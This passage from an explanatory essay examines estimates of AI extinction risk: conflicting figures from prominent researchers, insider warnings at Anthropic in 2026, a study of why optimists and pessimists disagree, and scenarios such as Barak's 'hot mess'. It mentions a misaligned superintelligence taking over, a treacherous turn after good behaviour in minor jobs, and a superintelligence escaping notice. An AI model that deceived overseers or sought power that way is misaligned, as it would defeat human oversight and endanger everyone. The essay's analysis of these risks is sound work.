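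Sources can report very different estimates for the same person. Axios gives Hinton's figure as 10–20%, while Amadori and colleagues list his estimate as 50% for extinction from loss of control over superintelligence. Quoting either figure without its date and exact question can make Hinton sound moderately or extremely worried, depending on which one is chosen.

Yudkowsky and Soares's title is a conditional prediction. It assumes that someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. A person could be 98% sure of the prediction and still put the chance of extinction at 49% if they thought there was an even chance that nobody would build one. Kraus recalls Yudkowsky going further and telling the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. An estimate that high implies almost no chance that a treaty or a better method will prevent this, or that the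 argument is mistaken.

### The warnings of September 2026

These numbers became widely known when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon wrote in a post that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives soften their language for the press. The post drew more than 110 million views within days.

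Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him publicly. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

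Hubinger's 10% is a very high estimate for extinction in the strict sense. If one takeover in four ended in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of takeover within ten years. Hubinger must either think takeover is that likely or expect AIs to be less willing to spare people than Greenblatt does.

Critics accuse the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their value and attract regulation that favours them, and Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had little to gain from the listing, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right. People who fear AI are also more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so we should expect some agreement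 among those who work in it.

Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% risk estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears a safety warning. If Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, nobody would board. The public's reading is reasonable, because someone too uncertain to put the risk below 10% can't call the technology safe.

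### Where optimists and pessimists part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found that differences in values, such as how much people care about the distant future, play a fairly small part in disagreements about AI's risks. They examined 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently broke down what each guest had said about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model combined the results. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196.

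On existential risk there were 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The researchers paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and in 82% of the 9,182 pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. They then looked for the *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else:

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
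|---|---|---|
| Causal: what leads to what | 40% | 29% |
| Forecast: what will happen | 26% | 11% |
| Factual: what is true now | 19% | 39% |
| Evaluative: what is desirable | 11% | 17% |

Guests discussed present facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether countermeasures can be relied on to prevent it. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with each new danger leading to a countermeasure, as spam led to spam filters. Yampolskiy replies that countermeasures help only if people survive the first failure, and that controlling a superintelligence forever would be like writing the most complex program in history and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years.

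Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that have no place for humans, while optimists most often argued that no credible path leads to superintelligence soon. Other optimists argued that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave to living things. But people train AIs rather than writing out their behaviour, so to say they are designed is to assume much of what is in dispute.

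Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and Koçak and colleagues did not judge whose premises were true. But an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they disagreed about forecasts and causes, and the experts barely changed their minds. Evidence could in principle settle such disagreements, though much of it may arrive late.

### The case for a low number

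Many people who give low estimates expect AI to change the world, but slowly and under human control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this the view of AI as "normal technology", in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They argue that after a new method is invented, companies have to turn it into products and organisations have to change how they work to use them, which takes decades. Regulation and legal liability slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

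On this view, people don't give an AI important powers until it has proved itself in less important work. An AI that took its orders as literally as a paperclip maximizer would fail at that stage, before anyone let it run a steelworks. People can also limit the damage from any AI with the methods they already use against accidents and criminals. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger of superintelligence seriously, report a similar argument from sceptics that even the most brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production.

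Someone who accepts this will assign lower probabilities to several of Carlsmith's steps at once. Thorstad's doubts that an AI would want power badly enough to disempower everyone are a reason to lower them further, and RAND's finding that the last survivors would be very hard to kill is a reason to think extinction is less likely still. Halving each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities reduces his total from 5% to 0.16%, so someone can arrive at a very small risk without being certain about any step.

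The argument is most persuasive about the physical world. An AI can't run factories that nobody has automated, and slow adoption gives people time to notice problems. The argument is less persuasive about AI research, because the companies that invent the methods are also the first to use them. Anthropic's engineers, for example, changed how they work within a couple of years. A record of good behaviour in unimportant jobs also doesn't rule out a treacherous turn.

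### Barak's "hot mess"

Someone can think Paperclipalypse is unlikely without being confident that all will go well. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak calls himself an optimist and thinks the years after 2030 will more likely than not be very good for humanity. But if the arrival of highly capable AI goes badly, he guesses that no single cause will be to blame. He calls this the "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

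In one example he sketches, people blame AI for job losses and turn against it, which slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their richest customers. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that does limited damage, and the American government panics and withdraws all new models from the public. From then on, only the labs and the security services use the best AI. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first.

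No AI in this scenario needs a goal of its own, and the likely result is war rather than extinction. Barak's judgement is plausible because many different combinations of smaller failures could lead to this scenario, whereas Paperclipalypse needs a particular series of events. The two aren't mutually exclusive, as he says of all his scenarios. A misaligned superintelligence would have the best chance of escaping notice if frightened governments were racing in secret and hiding their strongest AIs from outside scrutiny.

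### What the numbers are good for

Nobody has records of civilizations that built a superintelligence, the way insurers have records of house fires, so an estimate of this risk expresses how strongly someone believes disaster will happen. Waiting won't do much to test such estimates. Suppose one person gives disaster by 2070 a 5% chance and another gives it 50%. If humanity is doing fine in 2070, the first person will have given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 50%, so it favours the first person's estimate by less than two to one.

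The difference between 5% and 10% therefore means little, and it would be a mistake to average figures that describe different events. Superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years, so those records don't establish which estimate is right.

The numbers are more useful in an argument, where two people can use them to find the step they disagree about, and someone who changes one belief has to work out what follows from it. Carlsmith's first two steps looked uncertain in 2021. Anyone who thinks that companies can now build such AIs, and clearly want to, should set both steps to 100%. With his other figures unchanged, the total rises from 5% to about 10%. Good results from alignment research would be a reason to lower the probability of the third step, which would bring the total back down.

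A rough figure is enough for some decisions. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could agree that it justifies expensive precautions. To choose between precautions, they would also need to know how much each one reduces the risk and what other dangers it creates, and people who agree on the overall risk can still disagree about both.
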